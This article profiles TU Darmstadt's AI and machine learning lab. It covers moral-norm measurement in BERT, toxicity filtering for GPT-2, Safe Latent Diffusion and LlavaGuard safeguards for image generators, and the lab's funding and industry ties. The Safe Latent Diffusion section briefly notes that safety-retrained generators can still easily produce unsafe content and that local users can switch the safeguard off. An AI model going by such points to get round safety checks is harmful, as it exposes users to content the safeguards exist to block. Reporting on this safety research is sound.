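Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, replaced the older sentence encoder with one based on BERT, a language model from Google, and judged its moral scores more accurate. Two years later, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, dropped the answers and looked for a single direction in BERT's space of sentences that runs from bad actions to good ones.

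The researchers put 54 clearly good, clearly bad and neutral verbs into each of the ten questions. BERT turned every question into a vector, a list of numbers, and the researchers averaged the vectors for each verb. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the direction along which the verbs differed most. This "moral direction" accounted for about 26% of the variation. A new phrase's score is how far its vector extends along that direction, on a scale where "kill people" is −1.

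For comparison, 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and 234 online participants from ten countries answered yes or no to 117 questions such as "Should I steal money?". BERT's scores correlated with the share of yes answers at 0.78 for the Darmstadt group and 0.79 for the online group. These correlations are high, but when the researchers started from random verbs, they found a moderate correlation at best. BERT's text contains information about norms, and people who already know which verbs are good and bad can find it.

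People also disagreed with each other. On a scale from −1 (everyone answered no) to 1 (everyone answered yes), "eating meat" scored 0.0 in the Darmstadt group and 0.8 in the online group. BERT gave it a score of −0.6.

Schramowski and colleagues then used the direction to filter the output of another language model, GPT-2. Before GPT-2 adds a word, the program scores the sentence with each likely next word and removes the words that would take it below a threshold. They tested this on prompts that already tended towards toxic language, generating ten continuations for each. A commercial toxicity detector flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 71% of the prompts without the filter and 29% with the strictest threshold.

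### Whose morality?

The main objection to this kind of work came in a critique of a different system, Delphi, which was trained on crowdworkers' moral judgements. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue that Delphi, like any similar model, can at best reproduce the average opinion of the people behind its data. They describe ethics as a continuing debate in which people come to reject norms that most of them once accepted, and argue that an average of today's opinions can't replace that debate. They add that a model can't output a moral judgement neutrally, because calling an action bad tells people not to do it, even if the developers only meant to describe what others think.

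Schramowski and colleagues concede much of this. They write that language models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong" and that nobody should use them for moral advice. The norms come from the unknown people who wrote the training text, and Schramowski and colleagues say they only wanted to measure those norms. This is more cautious than the account of the Moral Choice Machine, which described extracting "deontological ethical reasoning" from text.

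The reply works for the measurements but not for the filter, because a program that removes words for scoring too low applies a standard of what is acceptable. This may not matter much for insults, since people largely agree about them. But a filter with a threshold of 0 would also tend to suppress sentences about eating meat, which about nine in ten of the online participants thought was fine.

A later study, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), cast doubt on whether the scores reflected any particular culture's moral views. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, including Schramowski, Rothkopf and Kersting, repeated the method in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. In a multilingual model, the correlation with the earlier human ratings ranged from 0.74 for Czech to 0.86 for English and Chinese. But they used the same ratings for every language,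 and none were collected specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. When they used a questionnaire answered by people in several countries, they found that differences between languages in the model didn't necessarily match differences between the people. The models also relied heavily on individual words and often mishandled negation, which is a serious fault in a method meant to tell "should" from "should not".

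By 2020, Jentzsch was at the German Aerospace Center's Institute for Software Technology in Cologne.

### Steering an image generator away from harm

Image generators raised the same problem more visibly. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, learned from billions of captioned pictures from the web, and its developers chose not to remove those marked as potentially inappropriate. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) used what the model had learned from such pictures to steer it away from generating similar ones. Schramowski and Manuel Brack shared first authorship of the paper, which appeared at CVPR 2023.

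A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of about 50 steps. At every step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once without any text. The program then exaggerates the difference, so that the image fits the prompt more closely. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third estimate, based on a list of unwanted things such as hate, violence and nudity:

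`new estimate = ε(z) + s × (ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ)`

`γ = μ × (ε(z, S) − ε(z))`

- `z` is the unfinished image, in the compressed form that the model works with.
- `ε(z)`, `ε(z, p)` and `ε(z, S)` are the noise estimates with no text, with the prompt `p`, and with the list of unwanted things `S`.
- `s` sets how strongly the prompt steers the image.
- `γ` is the safety term, which pushes away from whatever `S` would add.
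- `μ` decides how much of that push to apply to each number in the image. It is 0 where the prompt's estimate exceeds the unwanted one by at least a threshold λ. Elsewhere it grows with the gap between the two, up to a limit of 1. (The printed formula has "max" where such a limit requires "min", but the accompanying text describes a limit.)

Suppose the three estimates for one number are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.29, and `s` is 10. Ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 10 × 0.20 = 2.10. The prompt and unwanted estimates differ by only 0.01, so under the paper's "strong" setting μ is 1 and γ is 0.19. The new estimate is 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20, which reduces the prompt's contribution from 2.00 to 0.10. If the unwanted estimate had been 0.12, the gap of 0.18 would have exceeded the threshold and the result would have stayed at 2.10.

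Most settings leave the first few steps unchanged to preserve the overall composition. The method also builds up momentum, so its adjustments grow stronger where they keep going in the same direction.

### How well it worked

The researchers built a test set of 4,703 user-written prompts by searching a public gallery of generated images for 26 terms related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Only 1.5% of the prompts were themselves toxic, so a filter for bad words would have missed nearly all of them. The researchers generated ten images per prompt and evaluated them with two automatic classifiers.

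| Method | Images judged inappropriate |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 39% |
| Unwanted list as an ordinary "negative prompt" | 18% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 29% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 19% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 13% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 9% |

One of the classifiers came from the lab itself and often flagged harmless pictures. Schramowski and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate at about 9%, the same as the share of images still flagged at the maximum setting. The true share at that setting may therefore be close to zero, but the original 39% is probably too high as well. The negative prompt, a feature users already had, worked about as well as the medium setting but changed the images more.

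The claim that making the images safer did not reduce their quality is weaker. The score worsened from 14.4 to 18.8 on a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones. About 63% of users rated the safer images as equal or better in quality. The researchers took this as a slight preference for the safer images, but the figure doesn't show one because it includes ties.

They also tested for ethnic bias by asking for a "body" from each of 50 countries. For Japan, more than 75% of the images showed nudity, against an average of 35%. The strong setting reduced these figures to 12% and about 9%. Countries with high rates before still tended to have relatively high rates afterwards, so the method reduced the bias without removing it. The researchers concluded that someone still had to curate the training data. Schramowski listed LAION, which compiled the data, among his affiliations,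 so the criticism came partly from inside the organisation.

These measurements describe an image generator from 2022, and others have since tried different approaches. *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions* (2024) steers the image in its compressed form, without editing the model to remove unwanted concepts, while *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) changes the user's prompt. Both papers cite Safe Latent Diffusion, as well as research reporting that image generators retrained to forget unsafe content can still easily produce it. That research concerns a different kind of safeguard, but it is a reason not to trust a low score on a fixed set of prompts. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can also leave Safe Latent Diffusion off.

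### Judging images, and judging the judges

Schramowski and Brack's team offered four strengths because they recognised that a single list of unwanted things can't suit both an adult artist and a small child. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) made the rules themselves adjustable in *LlavaGuard*, a family of models that judge an image against a written safety policy. The user can change the policy, so the same image can pass under one version and fail under another.

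Human experts labelled each training image with a safety rating, a category of harm and a reason for the rating. The models have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is small for language models. Helff and colleagues report that the models were more accurate than existing safeguards and general vision-language models, and better at following different policies. They used the models to check large collections of training images and to moderate the output of image generators. The dataset and the models are public.

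An image generator can still be unfair after offensive pictures are removed. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024), supported by the same federal grant as Safe Latent Diffusion, found that multilingual image generators exaggerate stereotypes about men and women, and that rewording the prompt may not help. Like the moral scores in five languages, this is a reason not to assume that a safeguard tested in English will work in other languages.

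Lukas Struppek approached safety through security research. He began his doctorate in the lab in 2021, after a master's in industrial engineering in Karlsruhe. He studies attacks on machine learning models to reduce the risks to their security and to the privacy of their training data. Since 2024 he has also been a research scientist in Kersting's department at DFKI.

Schramowski had made the same move earlier, joining DFKI in 2022, a year before his doctoral studies ended. He became a research group leader there. DFKI lists him and Brack as co-authors of a 2024 evaluation of open-source European language models on translation.

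Felix Friedrich had worked on explanations before he worked on images. In 2023 he was first author of a paper classifying ways to stop models from taking shortcuts and another on instructing language models to change their values. *ActivationReasoning*, a 2026 conference paper by Lukas Helff, Stammer, Friedrich, Brack, Schramowski, Kersting and others, is about logical reasoning over a neural network's internal activations. With it, the group that had worked on explanations and safeguards returned to Kersting's original interest in logic.

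## How is the lab tied to the Centre for Cognitive Science, ELLIS, hessian.AI and DFKI?

Kersting runs a research department at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) as well as his university lab, so Schramowski and Struppek could take posts at DFKI and still work with him. Kersting also helps run TU Darmstadt's Centre for Cognitive Science, the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence (hessian.AI) and a programme of the European research network ELLIS. His robotics colleague Jan Peters also belongs to all four bodies, and several other Darmstadt professors belong to two or three.

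### The Centre for Cognitive Science and WhiteBox

TU Darmstadt dates the founding of its Centre for Cognitive Science to 25 February 2016. Its founding director was Constantin Rothkopf, according to CMBB's *Curriculum vitae Prof. Constantin A. Rothkopf, PhD*. He later worked with Kersting on the moral judgement studies. The centre's members include psychologists, computer scientists, biologists, engineers and sports scientists, who keep their professorships in their own departments. Kersting became a principal investigator there in 2017, soon after arriving in Darmstadt, and TU Darmstadt now lists him as one of three deputy directors.

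The centre gave Kersting partners for joint grants, several of which began in 2020. In April that year, the federal research ministry approved PlexPlain, a project he had proposed with Rothkopf, the psychologist Frank Jäkel and Florian Steinke. Its subject was how to explain linear programs, which find the best plan within a set of limits. One might work out how much electricity each power station should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. The answer is a list of numbers, and it can be hard to see why they are best. In October, Kersting, Rothkopf and Jäkel joined KompAKI, a five-year project on AI in the workplace with 11 research groups and eight companies.

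Kersting and Rothkopf then led the WhiteBox project together. A "black box" is a system whose answers people can see but whose workings they can't follow, such as most large neural networks. The human mind is a black box too, and cognitive scientists have long had to infer how it works from how people behave. WhiteBox applied this experience to AI and used AI to build models of people that researchers could understand. In December 2020, the state of Hesse approved 4.7 million euros for the project over four years, and work began in 2021.

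One result, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in January 2024, concerned how people make decisions. Suppose someone can have 40 euros for certain or toss a coin for 100 euros or nothing. The coin toss is worth 50 euros on average, but many people take the 40. Behavioural economists have theories about why people depart from the mathematical optimum in this way, but a program can also learn such a theory from data on many choices.

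WhiteBox researchers examined these machine-learned theories and concluded that AI could not yet easily automate cognitive science. Researchers still had to combine theory, machine learning and careful data analysis to explain why people decide as they do. The conclusion about automation may not hold for newer systems, but even a newer model can predict a choice correctly without explaining why the person made it.

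WhiteBox also helped develop a simulation game about AI for schools in Hesse. The project ended on 31 December 2025, after five years instead of the planned four. It is unclear whether the state added money for the extra year.

### ELLIS and its graduate school

The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) is a network of machine learning researchers organised in local units. It aims to create a European research institute spread over many sites. The network officially opened on 15 September 2020 with 30 units, including Darmstadt.

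TU Darmstadt's *CCS members join ELLIS* (2020) names six professors in the ELLIS unit's first team: Iryna Gurevych, Kersting, Heinz Koeppl, Peters, Stefan Roth and Rothkopf. All six were already core or associated members of the Centre for Cognitive Science, so at first the unit mostly gave existing colleagues a European connection. TU Darmstadt's *ELLIS Unit Darmstadt* now lists 13 professors, with Roth as director, but no longer includes Koeppl.

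Kersting is one of the unit's five ELLIS Fellows, the network's senior grade. He also co-directs the ELLIS programme on "Semantic, Symbolic and Interpretable Machine Learning". ELLIS programmes connect researchers in different places working on the same subject. This one closely matches his lab's work on combining neural networks with symbols and on explaining predictions.

According to ELLIS's *Unit Darmstadt*, the unit also leads ELIZA, a graduate school through which the German ELLIS units cooperate. ELIZA is one of the Konrad Zuse Schools. A joint school gives doctoral researchers contacts outside their own professor's group. The announcements about the Darmstadt unit mention no grant or new posts for Kersting's lab, so the lab may benefit mainly through reputation, contacts and recruitment.

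### hessian.AI and the Third Wave of AI

hessian.AI brought much more money. Thirteen universities in Hesse founded it as a joint institution in August 2020, with its main site at TU Darmstadt. TU Darmstadt's *Founding of the Hesse Centre for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the state's contribution as 20 additional professorships and 38 million euros over a five-year development phase. There were 22 founding scientists. Mira Mezini, a computer scientist at TU Darmstadt, and Kersting became the spokespeople, and they now have the title of co-director.

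If all the money went to the professorships, each would get 1.9 million euros, or 380,000 euros a year. That could pay for a professor and a few staff. But hessian.AI also provides computing infrastructure and supports start-ups. *RAI*, its page on a later project, mentions the 38 million euros in connection with computing. Either way, most of this money didn't go to Kersting's lab. The new professors work at universities across Hesse and lead their own groups.

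Outside reviewers assessed the plan before the state funded it. One of them, Bernhard Nebel, had taught Kersting in Freiburg. The jury for the German AI Award also had a member with a tie to Kersting.

Members of hessian.AI and the Centre for Cognitive Science then worked together on "The Third Wave of AI", which the state funded from 2021 to 2025. The name comes from a common account of the field's history, in which people first wrote rules for computers by hand and computers later learned from data. The third wave is meant to combine these approaches, an idea that had interested Kersting since his thesis. The project also laid the groundwork for a much larger application to the national government.

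### DFKI and "systems AI"

DFKI is a non-profit research organisation with public and private partners and sites in several German cities. It signed a letter of intent for a Darmstadt laboratory at the end of 2021 and announced the laboratory in June 2022. Hesse planned to contribute six million euros over three years and had approved the first two million, according to TU Darmstadt's *Strengthening basic AI research* (2022). The laboratory officially opened in March 2023.

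The laboratory has three research departments, each led by a professor at TU Darmstadt. Peters leads robot learning, Carsten Binnig leads decision support, and Kersting leads Foundations of Systems AI (SAINT). The six million euros were for the whole laboratory, so SAINT's share was smaller.

DFKI's Foundations of Systems AI department (SAINT) compares systems AI to systems biology. Systems biologists study how the parts of an organism work together, and SAINT does the same for the algorithms in an AI system. In Kersting's example, a neural network can read "120 km/h" on a road sign, but recognising that this limit makes no sense in a small village takes other knowledge.

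The two parts could work together as in this example, which uses made-up numbers. Suppose the sign is dirty and stands in a village, and the network gives a probability of 0.9 that it reads 120 and 0.1 that it reads 20. The network was trained on equal numbers of both signs and has no information about villages. A second part of the system stores how common each sign is there: 1 in 10 speed signs in villages reads 20, but only 1 in 10,000 reads 120. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for 20 and 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 for 120. The system should therefore give 20 a probability of about 99%, even though the network alone gave 120 a probability of 90%.

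SLASH, the lab's programming language, combines perception and rules in a similar way. The example is less persuasive than it was in 2022, since a large model trained on both images and text may well notice the odd speed limit without separate rules. Keeping perception and rules separate still helps when something goes wrong, because an engineer can check whether the network misread the sign or the rule about villages was wrong.

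SAINT also works on AI safety. DFKI says the aim is to prevent models from behaving in undesirable ways or producing harmful output, and to make AI systems easier to trace. The department has also built a pilot system for crisis management, which takes a user's description of a crisis and predicts how the people and organisations involved might behave. DFKI hopes this will lead to more forward-looking decisions, but its account includes no test results, and a confident wrong prediction could do harm in a real crisis.

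The same account calls Darmstadt a permanent DFKI site and marks its first anniversary. The celebration took place after August 2025, so the laboratory probably became permanent in late 2024 or 2025.

The lab's research often drew on several of these sources of support at once. *AtMan* (2023) explains the predictions of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, by changing the network's attention to different parts of the input. Its acknowledgements list SAINT, The Third Wave of AI and The Adaptive Mind (another Hessian project), along with federal and European grants, so it would be hard to say which of them paid for the result.

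### The Reasonable AI cluster

The application for Reasonable Artificial Intelligence (RAI), which grew out of The Third Wave of AI, succeeded in May 2025. RAI is a Cluster of Excellence, a large research project that German universities win in a national competition. Its funding runs from 1 January 2026 to the end of 2032. TU Darmstadt leads it, with researchers from Frankfurt, Würzburg, Tübingen, Bremen and Saarland. Sixteen of the 21 principal investigators are in Darmstadt.

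The case for RAI, as *RAI* presents it, is that current AI is unreasonable in three ways:

- It needs so much data and computing power that a few large companies dominate.
- It can't reason or deal easily with unfamiliar situations.
- It doesn't keep learning after training, so developers have to retrain it at great cost.

The flat statement that AI can't reason is now out of date. The other two complaints are stronger, especially the one about cost, because most universities can't afford to train the largest models.

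The cluster has four research labs. Systemic AI develops software for building systems out of many AI modules, including modules trained in different places. Observational AI combines perception with background knowledge, and its plan uses Kersting's road sign example again. Active AI works on programs that explore and keep learning. Challenging AI designs tests of what AI systems still can't do.

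It is unclear how much money RAI receives. idw, a German science news service, gives a total of 539 million euros a year for all 70 clusters. An equal share would be 7.7 million euros, but clusters differ in size, so RAI's amount could be quite different.

Kersting is one of the cluster's spokespersons. *RAI* gives Mezini and the computer scientist Marcus Rohrbach the same role, while TU Darmstadt's *Hamburg's First Mayor Tschentscher visits RAI* (2026) calls Kersting and Rohrbach the co-spokespersons. The mayor, Peter Tschentscher, was among the cluster's first guests that January. Simone Schaub-Meyer and Simon Kiefhaber showed him a computer vision system that detects movement and reports its direction and speed in real time.

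Hiring began soon afterwards. TU Darmstadt's *Research Associate / PostDoc (up to 4 positions)* (2026) invited applications by the end of March for one postdoctoral post in each of the four labs. The university also advertised a doctoral post in Systemic AI. These posts are in the cluster, but not necessarily in Kersting's group.

In late 2025, TU Darmstadt also advertised a professorship for "Ethical and Safe AI". The *Department of Computer Science* describes the job as developing AI systems that respect human values and social norms and stay controllable in safety-critical situations. The university would appoint either a tenure-track W2 professor or an established W3 professor, who would belong to hessian.AI and take an active part in RAI. The professor would teach four hours a week during the semester, half the usual load. The subject is close to Schramowski's work on moral norms and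 safer images, but the professor would lead a separate group. It is unclear whether anyone has taken the post.

### Aleph Alpha

The lab is also tied to industry through Aleph Alpha, the Heidelberg company behind the language model Luminous. Kersting is an investor in the company, though the size of his stake is unclear, so he has a financial interest when his lab works with it or tests its models. The lab still published Luminous's poor results in its study of causal questions.

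In August 2024, TU Darmstadt and Aleph Alpha's research arm set up a joint laboratory, Lab 1141. Hütig (2024) explains in *Lab 1141 for safe and transparent GenAI* that the number gives the alphabet positions of the letters in AA, for Aleph Alpha, and DA, for Darmstadt. Aleph Alpha agreed to pay for new doctoral posts at the university through fellowships, and the partners planned internships and joint symposia. Both described the goal as safe and transparent generative AI, but Aleph Alpha (2024) also wanted to improve its own products, an aim Hütig doesn't mention. Doctoral researchers in such a partnership may get data and computing power that a university can't provide, but the company also has an interest in what they study.

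Aleph Alpha's finances have since worsened. Its consolidated balance sheet, *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, shows that equity fell from 107.9 million euros to 78.1 million over the year. Accumulated losses rose by 34.1 million.

In April 2026, Aleph Alpha and the larger Canadian AI company Cohere announced that they would combine, and they agreed on terms in September. According to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026), the combined company will keep the name Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. The deal still needed regulatory approval in September, and the companies expected to complete it later that year.

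Cohere and Aleph Alpha call their deal a merger, but Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) describes it as in effect a takeover by Cohere. The late-October report covered a funding round in which Cohere sought up to 4.7 billion euros. The lead investor was the Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl and already a shareholder in Aleph Alpha. The plan to keep research in Heidelberg is a good sign for Lab 1141, but it is unclear whether Cohere will keep funding doctoral posts in Darmstadt.

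Kersting's group also belongs to the Soofi consortium, which is developing open European language models with 20 million euros from the federal economics ministry. TU Darmstadt's *AI for Europe* (2026) reports that the consortium presented first results for its model Soofi S in June 2026.

### Who belongs to the lab?

It is unclear how much the AIML Lab itself has grown through these ties. Its home page describes its people as working "across TU Darmstadt, Hessian.AI, and international partners", which is probably accurate but makes them hard to count.

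The lab's own staff are the people TU Darmstadt employs in Kersting's group. SAINT's researchers work for DFKI, although its office is in a TU Darmstadt building. Some people, such as Struppek, have belonged to both, so adding the two staff lists would count them twice. Most professors in hessian.AI and RAI run their own groups, whose staff shouldn't count towards Kersting's lab. Doctoral researchers on Aleph Alpha fellowships are a less obvious case, because the company pays for their university posts. If they work in Kersting's group, it makes sense to count them as part of the lab.
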